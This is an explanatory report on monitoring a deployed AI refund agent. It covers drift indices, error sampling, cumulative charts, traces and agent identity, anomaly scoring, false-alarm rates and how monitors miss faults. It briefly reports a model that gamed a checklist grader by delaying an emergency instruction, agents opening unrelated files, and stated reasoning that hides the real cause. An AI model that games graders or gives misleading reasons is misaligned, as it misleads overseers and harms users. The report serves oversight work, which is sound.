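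The researchers ran into this problem in an experiment with an agent that worked through a computer's command line. They considered two controls that would refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. A record of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether either control was acceptable. They reran only the runs that each control would have interrupted, starting from saved copies of the system. This led to the same decisions as live tests, with about half as many calls to the agent. An organisation can do this only if it saved the copies beforehand. The traces also need to show when harm occurred. Without this information, the highest level of harm the researchers had to allow for under a control that stops the agent rose by up to two and a half times.

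Even this method depends on nothing else having changed. Zhao and colleagues warn that if the vendor replaces the model but keeps the product's name, the old traces describe a system that no longer exists. The 30,000 clean tests were also run on the old system. The new model may well be better on average, but the retailer can no longer use those tests to claim that it opens the wrong file in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. At the least, the retailer should reassess the agent's most serious failures and rerun a sample of the tests.

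### Whether assessments predict or reduce harm

In Optro's 2026 report *When AI leaves the chat and enters the workflow*, 30% of organisations had never tested how they would cope with an agent's failure. Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026) gives the share as nearly 30%. Optro, formerly AuditBoard, sells software for governance, risk and compliance, according to TechIntelPro's *Optro 2026 Risk Intelligence Report* (2026), so it has an interest in making companies feel unprepared.

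Optro's *Agentic AI governance* (2026) explains that the figure comes from a survey about how organisations plan for disruption. The figure therefore seems to concern exercises that practise for a failure, more than tests that measure how often an agent fails. For example, the retailer might switch the agent off one morning and see whether its staff can handle the day's 330 claims by hand. At six minutes each, the claims would take 33 hours, so four or five people would have to spend the whole day on them.

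The 30% that have never tested for agent failure may include organisations that have no agents to test. In a different survey by Optro, only 47% were using agents or planning to, well below the up to 70% that may have tested for failure. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of organisation, or some respondents may have counted a discussion around a table as a test.

Optro's disruption survey, *When business continuity fails*, reports that 92% of its 506 senior leaders were confident of meeting their recovery objectives, but only 39% had met their target recovery time in their most significant disruption. The survey covered disruptions of all kinds, and some leaders may be confident because they have since fixed what went wrong. Still, confidence in a plan that nobody has tried out appears to be a poor guide to how well it will work.

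There is little evidence on whether risk assessments predict or reduce harm from AI. Cox wrote that little research had rigorously checked whether risk matrices improve decisions, but that was in 2008 and concerned only one tool. For frontier models, Ziosi and colleagues report that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, regularly misses failures that appear after release. They also cite studies suggesting that testers who see only a model's outputs detect too few risks. A deployer such as the retailer usually sees little more than those outputs.

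Developers of frontier models have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast. A safety case cannot rule out a danger that nobody has identified, and a long, careful document may make people feel safer than they are.

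It is hard to measure whether an assessment reduces harm, because a useful one can lead people to prevent the harm it predicts. If the assessor predicts a leak, the retailer restricts the agent's access, and no leak happens, the restriction may have prevented a leak, or there may have been none to prevent. Comparing companies that assess their agents with companies that don't would not show whether assessment helps either, since those that do are probably more careful in general, with better staff training and better software.

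An organisation can at least check its own forecasts by comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones, as one international standard recommends. The retailer can do this quickly for common failures if it writes down its estimates before launch. A forecast of 100 wrong decisions a month would look doubtful after a month with 200. A forecast of a 1 in 100,000 chance of the leak per decision is much harder to test, because the retailer would need two and a half years without a leak to reject a higher figure with 95% confidence.

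## What continuous monitoring of data and outcomes can show

A retailer that forecasts 100 wrong refund decisions a month still has to check the forecast against actual results, which it can do through continuous monitoring. Monitoring may reveal a fault long before many customers complain, or miss it for months, depending on what the retailer measures and how many decisions its staff check.

### The monitoring cycle

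The retailer first chooses a measure, such as the share of claims refused. It records the usual value as a baseline and sets a threshold for how large a change should raise an alarm. At regular intervals it takes a new sample and compares it with the baseline. If the difference crosses the threshold, someone investigates, corrects any fault, and sets a new baseline if the correction has changed the usual value.

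Naveed and colleagues found that existing monitoring tools largely automate observing a system, detecting problems and sending alerts, while people still do much of the configuration, investigation and repair. There is also little evidence of how well the tools work. Of the 78 sources in their review that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live use.

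The retailer can measure three things:

- inputs, such as the size of each claim,
- decisions, such as the share of claims refused,
- outcomes, meaning whether each customer was in fact owed the money.

Inputs and decisions are easy to measure because the retailer's computers already record them for all 10,000 claims a month. Large changes also show up quickly. At a refusal rate of 12%, the agent refuses about 40 claims a day, and chance seldom moves that number by more than 12. If the rate rose to 19%, the agent would refuse about 63 claims a day, and the increase would be noticeable within a day or two.

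The refusal rate doesn't show whether refusals are right, and it can stay level while the agent gets worse. If the agent wrongly refuses 50 more people and wrongly pays 50 others, the number of refusals doesn't change. Only outcomes can reveal these errors, and outcomes take more work to establish. None of these measures covers the steps the agent took, which behavioural analysis examines.

### A measure of changed inputs

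Banks often use the population stability index to check whether current loan applicants resemble the people whose records they used to build a credit model. The retailer can use it in the same way for claims. It sorts the claims into bins by size and compares each bin's share of claims with its share in the baseline:

index = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

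In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive when a bin grows and negative when it shrinks, so every change adds to the total.

| Claim size | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Large | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |

The index is about 0.06. By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as no substantial change, so the retailer gets no alert, even though large claims have risen by half, from 2,000 to 3,000 a month. If small, medium and large claims average £20, £80 and £180, the average claim has risen from £70 to £86, and the retailer may be paying out over a fifth more.

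The cut-offs for the index are rules of thumb. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a substantial change begins at 0.25, but in *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, it begins at 0.2. When du Pisanie and colleagues moved ten percentage points of simulated loan applicants from one bin to another, the index reached only 0.095. Moves of five points gave 0.010 for one attribute and 0.024 for another. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one period and holds even a few people in the other.

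They suggest a simpler measure, the overlap between the two distributions. The retailer takes the smaller of the two shares in each bin and adds these smaller shares up, which gives 40% + 30% + 20% = 90%. A manager can see at once that a tenth of the claims have moved.

The index can raise false alarms by chance when there are few cases. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census income data with 14 attributes and no real change. With a threshold of 0.2, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days at 50 cases a day, on 29 days at 100 cases, on about 12 at 150, and on fewer than two at 200.

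Most of this follows from how the index is calculated. When nothing has changed, its average is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of cases. With ten bins and 50 cases, that average is 0.18, so at least one of 14 attributes will nearly always exceed 0.2. With the retailer's three bins and 330 claims a day, it is 0.006, far below that threshold. Singh also concludes that stricter thresholds reduce false alarms for other drift measures, but the preprint's tables give the same counts with and without the stricter thresholds, so that result needs checking.

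Very large samples cause the opposite problem for tests of statistical significance. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test finds this change significant, although it would make no practical difference to the bank. A threshold should therefore reflect how much change would matter, as well as how much could happen by chance.

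### Why inputs and errors can change separately

An alarm about changed inputs is a reason to investigate, but the decisions may still be as good as before. If the agent handles large and small claims equally well, a rise in large claims doesn't raise its error rate. Sometimes the recorded data change even though the risk they are meant to measure has not. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats frequent credit checks as a sign of risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everybody's record for marketing purposes. Every applicant now has one more check, so the model rates them as riskier, although nobody's ability to repay has changed.

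Two changes can also cancel each other out. In another of their simulations, applicants had made fewer credit enquiries but held more credit cards elsewhere. The average predicted risk of default fell only from 9.9% to 9.7%, so an analyst who looked only at that average would have missed both changes.

Decisions can get worse even when the inputs don't change. For example, when a dishonest customer learns to write a claim exactly like an honest one, the message, amount and timing look normal, but the right decision is now different. Monitoring the inputs can't reveal this kind of drift, however much data is collected.

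*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested a combination of monitors that did not use outcomes on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial changes added. The monitors detected the changes in every test where the inputs had moved, but in none where only the relation between the inputs and fraud had changed. Real changes are probably less tidy than artificial ones, so a perfect detection rate shouldn't be expected elsewhere. But any monitor that does not use outcomes would, as a matter of logic, miss a change that leaves the inputs the same.

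### How long a doubled error rate can go unnoticed

Staff can count wrong decisions by checking a random sample each month. The retailer's staff compare 200 decisions with the courier's records and the returns policy. At an error rate of 1%, they find two errors on average, but three or four are common. The retailer therefore raises an alarm only when they find six or more, which would happen by chance about once in five years.

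If the error rate doubles to 2%, the sample contains four errors on average, and the chance of finding six or more is about 21% a month. Detection therefore takes nearly five months on average (1 ÷ 0.21). During that time the agent makes 100 extra wrong decisions a month, or about 470 before the alarm.

The retailer could lower the threshold to five errors and accept more false alarms, or check more decisions. It could also use a cumulative chart, which carries evidence over from one month to the next. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the usual formula:

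new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this month's value − normal value − allowance)

The allowance stops small chance variations from building up. Here the normal value is two errors and the allowance is one, so each month the retailer adds the month's errors to its running total and subtracts three. It never lets the total fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches four. If staff find five errors in January and five in February, the total rises to two and then to four, which triggers the alarm. The simple rule would not trigger an alarm in either month, however long the retailer continued to make five errors a month.

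The table compares the options when the error rate doubles.

| Decisions checked each month | Alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 errors | 19 months | 2.7 months | 270 |
| 200 | 6 errors | 62 months | 4.7 months | 470 |
| 200 | Cumulative total of 4 | 88 months | 4.2 months | 420 |
| 400 | 9 errors | 48 months | 2.5 months | 250 |
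| 1,000 | 18 errors | 72 months | 1.4 months | 140 |

The cumulative chart is better than the six-error rule on both counts and needs no extra checks, but it is only slightly faster. Larger samples help much more. At six minutes per decision and £25 an hour, increasing the sample from 200 checks to 1,000 would take another 80 hours and cost another £2,000 a month. If the error rate doubled, the larger sample would avoid 330 wrong decisions, worth about £13,000 at £40 per error, so the extra checks would pay for themselves only if such doublings happened more often than about once every six or seven months. This calculation leaves out any non-financial benefits and the faults that the larger sample might reveal before any doubling.

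Real monitoring involves the same compromise between speed and false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for checking whether clinical risk models treat groups of patients equally, used cumulative charts in 48 simulated runs, each with an artificial change. Doubling the alarm threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but missed changes rose from seven to ten. In the runs where the chart detected the change, the average delay rose from about 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods.

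A monthly sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Two errors in 200 give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%. One attendee at the NIST workshops complained that people ignore this kind of uncertainty, according to Rao and colleagues. If staff find one error in January and three in February, the estimate rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, and a manager may think the agent has become three times worse, although the difference could be due to chance.

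### Outcomes that arrive late

These delays hold only if staff can establish the right answer within the month. If the courier takes two months to supply its records, the agent makes another 200 extra wrong decisions before anyone can count them. Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. For card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers notice charges they didn't make. For loans, du Pisanie and colleagues describe waiting 12 months to compare predicted defaults with actual ones.

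A lender can shorten the wait for outcomes by using an early sign of trouble, such as a missed first payment. It has to compare loans of the same age, because loans granted in March will usually have fewer defaults by June than loans granted a year earlier, even if the model has become worse. Early signs may also mislead, because a borrower can forget one payment and then repay in full.

Another partial remedy is to estimate accuracy from the system's own confidence. Suppose the refund agent gives 9,000 of its decisions a 99.5% chance of being right and the other 1,000 a 94.5% chance. If those figures are accurate, the retailer should expect 45 + 55 = 100 errors. If harder claims become more common and the split changes to 8,000 and 2,000, the estimate rises to 150, and the retailer has a warning before any outcomes are known.

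The method works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that decisions with a stated confidence of 95% are right 95% of the time. When the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, the system loses its calibration, and Solozobov notes that its confidence estimates then tend to be too high. The agent that relies on a wrong delivery date still has a clear date and a clear rule to apply, so its stated confidence does not drop while it refuses people who are owed money.

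*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a method called D3M, which uses disagreement between plausible versions of a model as a sign that its performance has worsened. It is designed to ignore harmless changes, which would save staff many pointless investigations. Its guarantees on false alarms and detection hold only under certain assumptions, and results varied between runs. In the delivery date case, all versions of the model would probably give the same wrong answer. Such estimates can help staff decide when to check real outcomes earlier than planned, but staff still need to make that check.

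### Outcomes that nobody sees

Monitoring outcomes can't show whether every decision was right. When the agent pays a claim, the customer sends the goods back, and warehouse staff can check whether they match her description. When the agent refuses a claim, the customer keeps the goods, and the retailer gets no further evidence of whether the claim was valid unless she appeals.

Suppose the agent pays 8,800 claims a month and refuses 1,200, with 30 wrong payments and 70 wrong refusals. The error rate calculated from the warehouse's data would be about 0.3%, but the rate among refusals would be nearly 6%. If wrong refusals doubled to 140, the warehouse's figure would hardly change.

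An employer can see how well the people it hired perform, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists lending, school admissions, hiring, health care and criminal justice as areas with this problem, and calls learning only from accepted cases naive.

A retailer can check its refund refusals fairly cheaply. Staff can investigate 100 refusals a month, chosen at random, and ask the courier when each parcel really arrived. To check its own refusals, a lender would have to grant some loans it would normally refuse and see who repays. This costs money when borrowers default and may leave them with debts they can't manage. A court could hardly release prisoners at random to test a prediction about reoffending.

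A system's advice can also change the outcome it predicted. If software warns that a patient is about to become seriously ill, a doctor may treat her and prevent the illness, which makes the warning look like a mistake. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) offers a correction that gives more weight to patients whose treatment, or lack of it, was unlikely given the prediction and their condition. If one in five patients with a certain warning goes untreated, each untreated patient counts five times. Before monitoring starts, the hospital must complete a study of how doctors respond to the warnings. The correction also depends on the hospital having recorded why doctors treated some patients and not others.

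### Choosing which decisions to check

A random sample of decisions measures the error rate without bias but catches few errors. To catch 90% of the errors through random checks alone, an organisation would have to check 90% of all decisions.

Staff can catch more errors by starting with the decisions the agent is least confident about. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends a similar order for medical AI, because models often perform worst where their predictions are most uncertain. But staff who checked only uncertain decisions would miss the errors the agent makes with confidence, including those caused by the wrong delivery dates.

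*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Staff check every decision whose confidence falls below a threshold, and a random share of the rest. Each error found in the random share counts for more, to make up for the decisions nobody checked. If staff check all 1,000 low-confidence decisions and 5% of the other 9,000, each error found in the second group counts as 20. Finding 40 errors in the first group and three in the second would suggest 40 + 3 × 20 = 100 errors overall. This estimate is rough, because finding one more or one fewer error in the second group would change it by 20.

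The method then adjusts the confidence threshold after each error that staff find, so that no more than a chosen share of errors escapes review in the long run. It does this whatever the quality of the confidence scores, although poor scores mean more checking. The gap between the chosen share and the actual one, on average, is at most:

(1 ÷ step size + 1 ÷ random checking rate) ÷ number of errors

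The step size controls how far the threshold moves each time. With a step of 0.05 and random checks of 5%, the share of errors that escape can exceed the target by at most 40 divided by the number of errors. A retailer with a target of at most 10% could be sure only that no more than 50% had escaped after a month with 100 errors, and no more than about 13% after a year with 1,200.

The guarantee is therefore weak when errors are rare, as Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge. Their two tests on chatbot responses used collections in which 21% and 30% of the responses were unsafe, far above the retailer's 1%. They offer a variant that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions and works better when errors are rare. However, an agent that is wrong 1% of the time would meet a 1% limit even if nobody checked its decisions. Both versions also assume that the person checking is always right.

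The retailer can use similar weighting to measure the error rate more precisely with the same number of checks. Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, sorts decisions into groups, samples more heavily where errors seem likely, then corrects for the uneven sampling. The gain in precision may shrink if the guess about where errors lie is badly wrong.

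### A fault that was there from the start

Since its launch, the refund agent might have counted the 30-day limit from the day a parcel was sent instead of the day it arrived. The baseline refusal rate of 12% would then include people who were owed refunds. The error would be constant, so a drift measure would not detect it. The monthly sample would contain these errors, but the alarm at six goes off only when there are more errors than usual.

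The remedy is to compare the agent with a standard other than its own past performance. In the first month, staff could decide 200 claims themselves without seeing the agent's answers, then review every claim where the two decisions differ. The retailer should also set an acceptable error rate based on the harm errors cause, so that even a steady 1% error rate can count as too high.

People doing the comparison can make the same mistake as the agent, as with the wrong delivery date, or fail to look for the fault. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which software writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient and leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if the chest pain returns. If the checklist for reviewing notes has no item on follow-up advice, the note passes, however carefully the reviewer uses the checklist.

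### Averages that hide a group

Suppose 5% of the retailer's customers write in poor English, and a new version of the model misreads more of their messages. The error rate on their claims rises from 1% to 5%, but the overall rate rises only to 1.2% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5%). These customers receive 25 wrong decisions a month instead of five. The monthly sample of 200 includes about ten of their claims, and the chance that it contains at least six errors, enough to trigger an alarm, is only about 3.5% in any month.

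If staff check 100 claims from this group separately and raise an alarm at four errors, they have about a 74% chance of detecting the change in the first month. A false alarm would occur about once every four and a half years. The retailer has to give these claims less weight when it calculates its overall error rate, because the sample contains far more of them than their share of all claims.

Repeating this for twenty groups would take 2,000 checks a month, and there would be a false alarm for at least one group in nearly a third of months. With stricter thresholds, the retailer would have fewer false alarms but take longer to notice real problems. It is probably better to check a few groups every month, where the risk assessment gives a specific reason to expect trouble, and to check the others in turn.

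The retailer may also not know which customers belong to a group. It can recognise poor English from their messages, but it has no record of who is disabled, and collecting that information would create a privacy risk.

### When a measure becomes a target

If the manager responsible for the agent gets a bonus for reducing appeals, the manager can make the appeal form harder to find. The dashboard then shows fewer appeals, but the agent refuses as many valid claims as before. The manager could also tell the agent to pay anyone who threatens to complain, which would reduce appeals but increase wrong payments.

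The same thing can happen without any intention to cheat. Some organisations use an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria, and keep whichever version scores highest. If the judge fails to detect an error, versions that make the error lose no points, and the error may become more common. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a team can cause this without retraining a model, by trying many versions of its instructions to the model and choosing by score.

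In one study of medical advice, a model earned points for each item on a checklist. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call the emergency services, and made up the points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by doctors' criteria that it had not been trained on. In another study, new instructions reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to the study's judge, but correct diagnoses also fell by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Several of the cited studies are preprints, and the one on medical advice did not measure harm to patients.

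Adding a second measure helps when it would reveal the obvious way to cheat on the first. A retailer that rewards fewer appeals should also count wrong payments and wrong refusals in a random sample of decisions. For changes to the system, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new versions on cases not used in development, with assessors who don't know which version produced which answer. Those cases are no longer an independent test once their results guide further changes. If the retailer's staff use this month's 200 checked decisions to rewrite the agent's instructions, they need a new sample to test whether the new version is better.

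## What behavioural analysis of AI agents can show

If an AI agent issues the correct refund but opens an unrelated customer's file along the way, checking the outcome will not reveal this. Behavioural analysis could, but only if the organisation has a record of the steps and knows which agent took them.

### How a trace links the steps of a run

A trace usually consists of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a call to the model or a search of the order database, with its start and end times. It also includes an identifier for the run and another for the span that led to it. An investigator can therefore see that a £60 payment followed from a particular model output, and that the model had just received a particular order file.

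OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises software records, has drafted a common format for agent records. Under its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a span can hold the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation it belongs to, and the type of any error. Separate fields record the model the software requested and the model that answered. By comparing these two fields, a retailer may be able to tell when a vendor replaced one version of a model with another under the same general name.

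The format is still in development, so records from different vendors may not match. Storing the model's instructions and the customer's messages is optional. Without them, the trace of a wrong refusal would show that the agent called the model and then refused, but not what the customer had written.

When one agent passes work to another, the monitoring vendor Honeycomb advises that the calling agent record the hand-off and the called agent record its own steps under its own name. Without both records, an investigator may find an error but not which agent made it.

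### Why each agent needs its own identity

If the refund agent shares an account with a clerk, the access log cannot show which of them opened a file. NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that people commonly give agents their personal or work credentials and warns that this leaves gaps in accountability.

A shared account also makes the baseline unreliable. A clerk has good reasons to open the files of customers who haven't claimed a refund, for example to answer a question about a delivery. If the agent opens such a file through her account, the access looks like part of her work. If the agent had its own account, opening even one such file would stand out.

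NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to show how companies could do this with existing standards. The log would then record both the agent that acted and the person who authorised it. If a manager told the refund agent to pay a friend's late claim, an auditor could trace the payment to both the agent and the manager. The project is at an early stage, and the NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs it, is still asking for comments (*Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, web page).

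Few organisations seem to have this in place. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 28% of survey respondents could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or a system in all their environments, and another 46% in some. Only 21% kept a real-time inventory of agents. Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned the survey. Sharma (2026), an executive at the consultancy EY, similarly writes in *The AI risk that few organizations are governing* that most companies can count the people with access to their financial systems but few can count the agents, though he gives no figures.

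An agent missing from the inventory usually leaves no trace to analyse, because nobody has set it up to send one. Its actions may still appear in the order database's log, but under the name of the employee who installed it, which can make her work look unusually fast. A month without alerts is therefore evidence only about the agents in the inventory.

### Rules, baselines and AI graders

The simplest way to analyse a trace is to apply fixed rules. For example, a rule might require the customer number on every file the refund agent opens to match the number on the claim. Software can check this instantly, block any step that breaks the rule, and tell staff which rule the agent broke. But somebody has to think of each rule beforehand. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out in *TraceAegis* that trying to write a comprehensive set takes a lot of manual work and still leaves gaps.

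A statistical baseline of normal behaviour can reveal conduct that no rule prohibits. The idea comes from security tools that profile users and devices. If an accountant usually downloads about 20 files a day during office hours, the tool raises an alert when her account downloads 5,000 at three in the morning. For an agent, the profile might cover which tools it calls and in what order, how many steps it takes and how much data it reads.

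The retailer can also have an AI grader read each trace. Unlike a count of tool calls, a grader can take account of meaning. For example, if a customer wrote that her parcel arrived on Friday and the agent refused her claim because of an earlier delivery date, a grader might detect the contradiction.

AI graders are slower than simpler monitors. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports delays of 556 to 734 milliseconds for AI graders, compared with 32 milliseconds for its own small model. The delay hardly matters for a refund, but it could for an agent that has to wait for approval before each of 100 steps. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a small model trained to find the faulty step in a run, so that the system can stop before the next step. Its developers made faulty examples by altering correct runs and then completing them. They found that general-purpose models struggled to identify the faulty step.

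A grader cannot reliably judge an agent's run without seeing the evidence that determines success. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. Success depended on the final state of the database, but the grader read only the run, and it called 99% of runs failures. A successful run and an abandoned one could both end with the agent politely handing the customer over to a person.

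TraceAegis, a system by Liu and colleagues, checks both the order of an agent's actions and whether each action fits the circumstances. It reads tool calls at a gateway that they all pass through, so it doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning. It learns from normal runs which tools follow which, and a language model then summarises the conditions under which each action normally occurs. In the paper's example of a clinic's agent, patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics. If the agent sends someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the order of the steps is normal, but the check on circumstances should flag the run.

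An organisation that uses a closed model can see only its text and tool calls, so it can't use some methods that need data from inside the model. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that one of the most precise detectors reads the model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model relates parts of its input. The best single signal in Naagarajan and Streif's main test also came from inside the model.

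### Scoring a run by how unusual it is

A retailer can build a simple baseline by counting, in past runs, how often each step followed the one before. Suppose that after reading the customer's message, the refund agent looks up the order 90% of the time. After looking up the order, it opens the returns policy 80% of the time, and another customer's file 1% of the time. The score of a run is the negative logarithm of the probability of its sequence:

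score = −ln(probability of first transition × probability of second transition × …)

A run with the two usual transitions scores −ln(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.33. If the agent opens another customer's file instead of the policy, the score is −ln(0.9 × 0.01) = 4.7. If the retailer reviews every run that scores above 4, it will review only the second of these runs.

The 1% may include many harmless runs. For example, someone who received a present may claim a refund on an order another customer placed, so the agent has to open both customers' files. In 10,000 runs a month, about 90 would contain this transition (10,000 × 0.9 × 0.01), but no more than ten of them are out-of-task runs.

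The retailer also needs a rule for transitions that have never occurred. Their estimated probability is zero, which would make the score infinite. One solution is to give each one a probability of 1 in 10,000, which adds 9.2 to the score.

Longer runs also tend to score higher, because every transition adds to the total. Forty usual transitions, each with a probability of 0.9, add up to 4.2, so the retailer would review the run merely for being long. Dividing the total by the number of transitions solves this but can hide a single odd step. If a run has 19 transitions at 0.9 and one at 0.01, its average score is 0.33, while the short run with the same odd transition averages 2.4. Naagarajan and Streif avoid the problem by scoring a run by its most unusual step.

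How unusual a run is does not show whether its decision is right. For example, the agent may refuse a valid claim because the courier recorded the wrong delivery date. It reads the message, looks up the order and opens the policy, and these steps give the run a score of 0.33. A correct refusal with the same steps would get the same score, so no threshold could separate the two.

Failures of omission are also hard to find. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs to find the step after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. They could confirm such a step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had stopped while the task was still possible. If the refund agent ends a conversation without paying a valid claim, there may be no unusual step to detect.

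### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the retailer has a monitor that detects 90% of out-of-task runs and has a false alarm rate of 2%. Of 10,000 runs a month, ten are out-of-task. The monitor flags nine of them, along with about 200 of the other 9,990. Its precision is therefore 9 ÷ 209, or about 4%. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each takes about 35 hours a month and costs about £870 at £25 an hour.

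When real problems are rare, most of the alarms from a monitor with a 2% false alarm rate can be false. Overlooking this is a common mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security research, credits Axelsson with showing that the problem limits even very accurate attack detectors. In one large security centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

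The same fallacy can mislead readers of published results. The best version of TraceAegis had a precision of 97% on the clinic's agent and detected 96% of the abnormal runs. The published figures imply that about half of the runs in that test were abnormal, and that the false alarm rate was about 3.3%. On the retailer's 10,000 runs, a monitor with the same rates would flag about 10 real cases and 330 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 3%.

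Even with a precision of 4%, reviewing the monitor's alerts is much more efficient than checking runs at random. Staff who picked runs at random would need to review about 1,000 to find one out-of-task run, which would take 167 hours. With the monitor's alerts, they need to review about 23, which takes less than four hours.

The retailer can reduce the work by narrowing the rule, for example by flagging access to another customer's file only if that customer has no connection with the order. Suppose this rule detects seven of the ten out-of-task runs and has a false alarm rate of 0.2%. The retailer could instead keep the broad monitor and have an AI grader read its alerts before staff do. Suppose the grader forwards 90% of the real cases to staff and dismisses 90% of the false ones.

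| Monitor | Out-of-task runs found, of 10 | False alerts | Precision | Review time a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad monitor | 9 | 200 | 4% | 35 hours |
| Narrower rule | 7 | 20 | 26% | 4.5 hours |
| Broad monitor, then AI grader | 8 | 20 | 29% | 4.7 hours |

The narrower rule saves about £760 a month in staff time but misses two more out-of-task runs, so it is worth using only if such a run costs the retailer less than about £380 on average. Using the grader saves a similar amount and misses only about one more run, which raises the break-even cost to about £840, minus the grader's running cost. The grader can't catch the run that the broad monitor missed, and it will help less if it flags the same harmless runs as that monitor.

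In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) used an alarm to decide when to bring in a stronger, more expensive model. Their agent carried out 361 tasks on a desktop computer. The alarm called in the stronger model on 38 runs, which rescued 23 of 70 failures. It was set to flag no more than 10% of successful runs, with 95% confidence, but had no guarantee on how many failures it would catch. Naagarajan and Streif also allow their monitor to flag 10% of good runs. For the retailer, that would mean about 1,000 false alerts a month, or 167 hours of review. The two researchers suggest using such a monitor to rank runs for review, so the retailer could spend ten hours checking the 60 runs with the highest scores.

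Review time matters because people stop reading when there are too many alerts. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a report by the security vendor Vectra AI in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who faced thousands of alerts a day, abandoned them, and went back to inspecting the data by hand, guided by intuition and the news.

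Sending more alerts to staff can therefore make an organisation less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose the retailer's reviewer has five hours a month to review alerts. She could spend over ten minutes on each of the grader's 28 alerts, or less than a minute and a half on each of the broad monitor's 209. If rushing makes her miss half of the nine real cases in the longer list, she finds four or five, whereas she could find all eight real cases in the shorter list.

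### When normal behaviour changes

An agent's behaviour can change overnight when the vendor updates the model, whereas an employee's habits usually change slowly. Suppose the new version opens the returns policy before it looks up the order, which the old version did in only 1% of runs. Nearly every run now scores above 4, and staff receive thousands of alerts even though the agent's decisions have not changed.

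The retailer then needs a new baseline, which it can prepare by running the new model on past claims before launch. But a baseline made from the new model's own runs may include that model's faults. If the new model opens a stranger's file in 5% of runs after looking up the order, that transition adds only 3.0 to the score, and the run stays below the threshold of 4 even though the fault has become more common.

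Naagarajan and Streif guard against this by building their baseline only from runs known to have succeeded. The retailer could do the same with runs that its staff have checked against outside records. It should also keep its fixed rules throughout the change, because a rule against opening strangers' files applies however often the agent opens them.

A baseline can go out of date even if the agent stays the same. In one test, Naagarajan and Streif changed the model that played the customers. A monitor that compared the wording of each run with that of successful runs then fell from 0.805 to 0.547, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A monitor based on the agent's internal signals did not get worse. Real customers could have a similar effect if many began using chatbots to write their claims.

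### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and a reviewer with ten minutes per alert will naturally read it first. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites research that found this reasoning often does not match the computation that produced the answer. For example, an agent may write that it refused a claim because of the date, even though the customer's poor English also affected the result.

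The retailer can test a stated reason by changing the fact it refers to. If the agent says it refused a claim because it came 34 days after delivery, staff can run a copy of the case with a delivery date 20 days before the claim. If the agent still refuses, the date was not the whole reason. If it now pays, the date mattered, but something else may have mattered too. Staff can check this by changing the wording of the message and keeping the date. Each test needs several runs, because an agent may answer the same claim differently each time.

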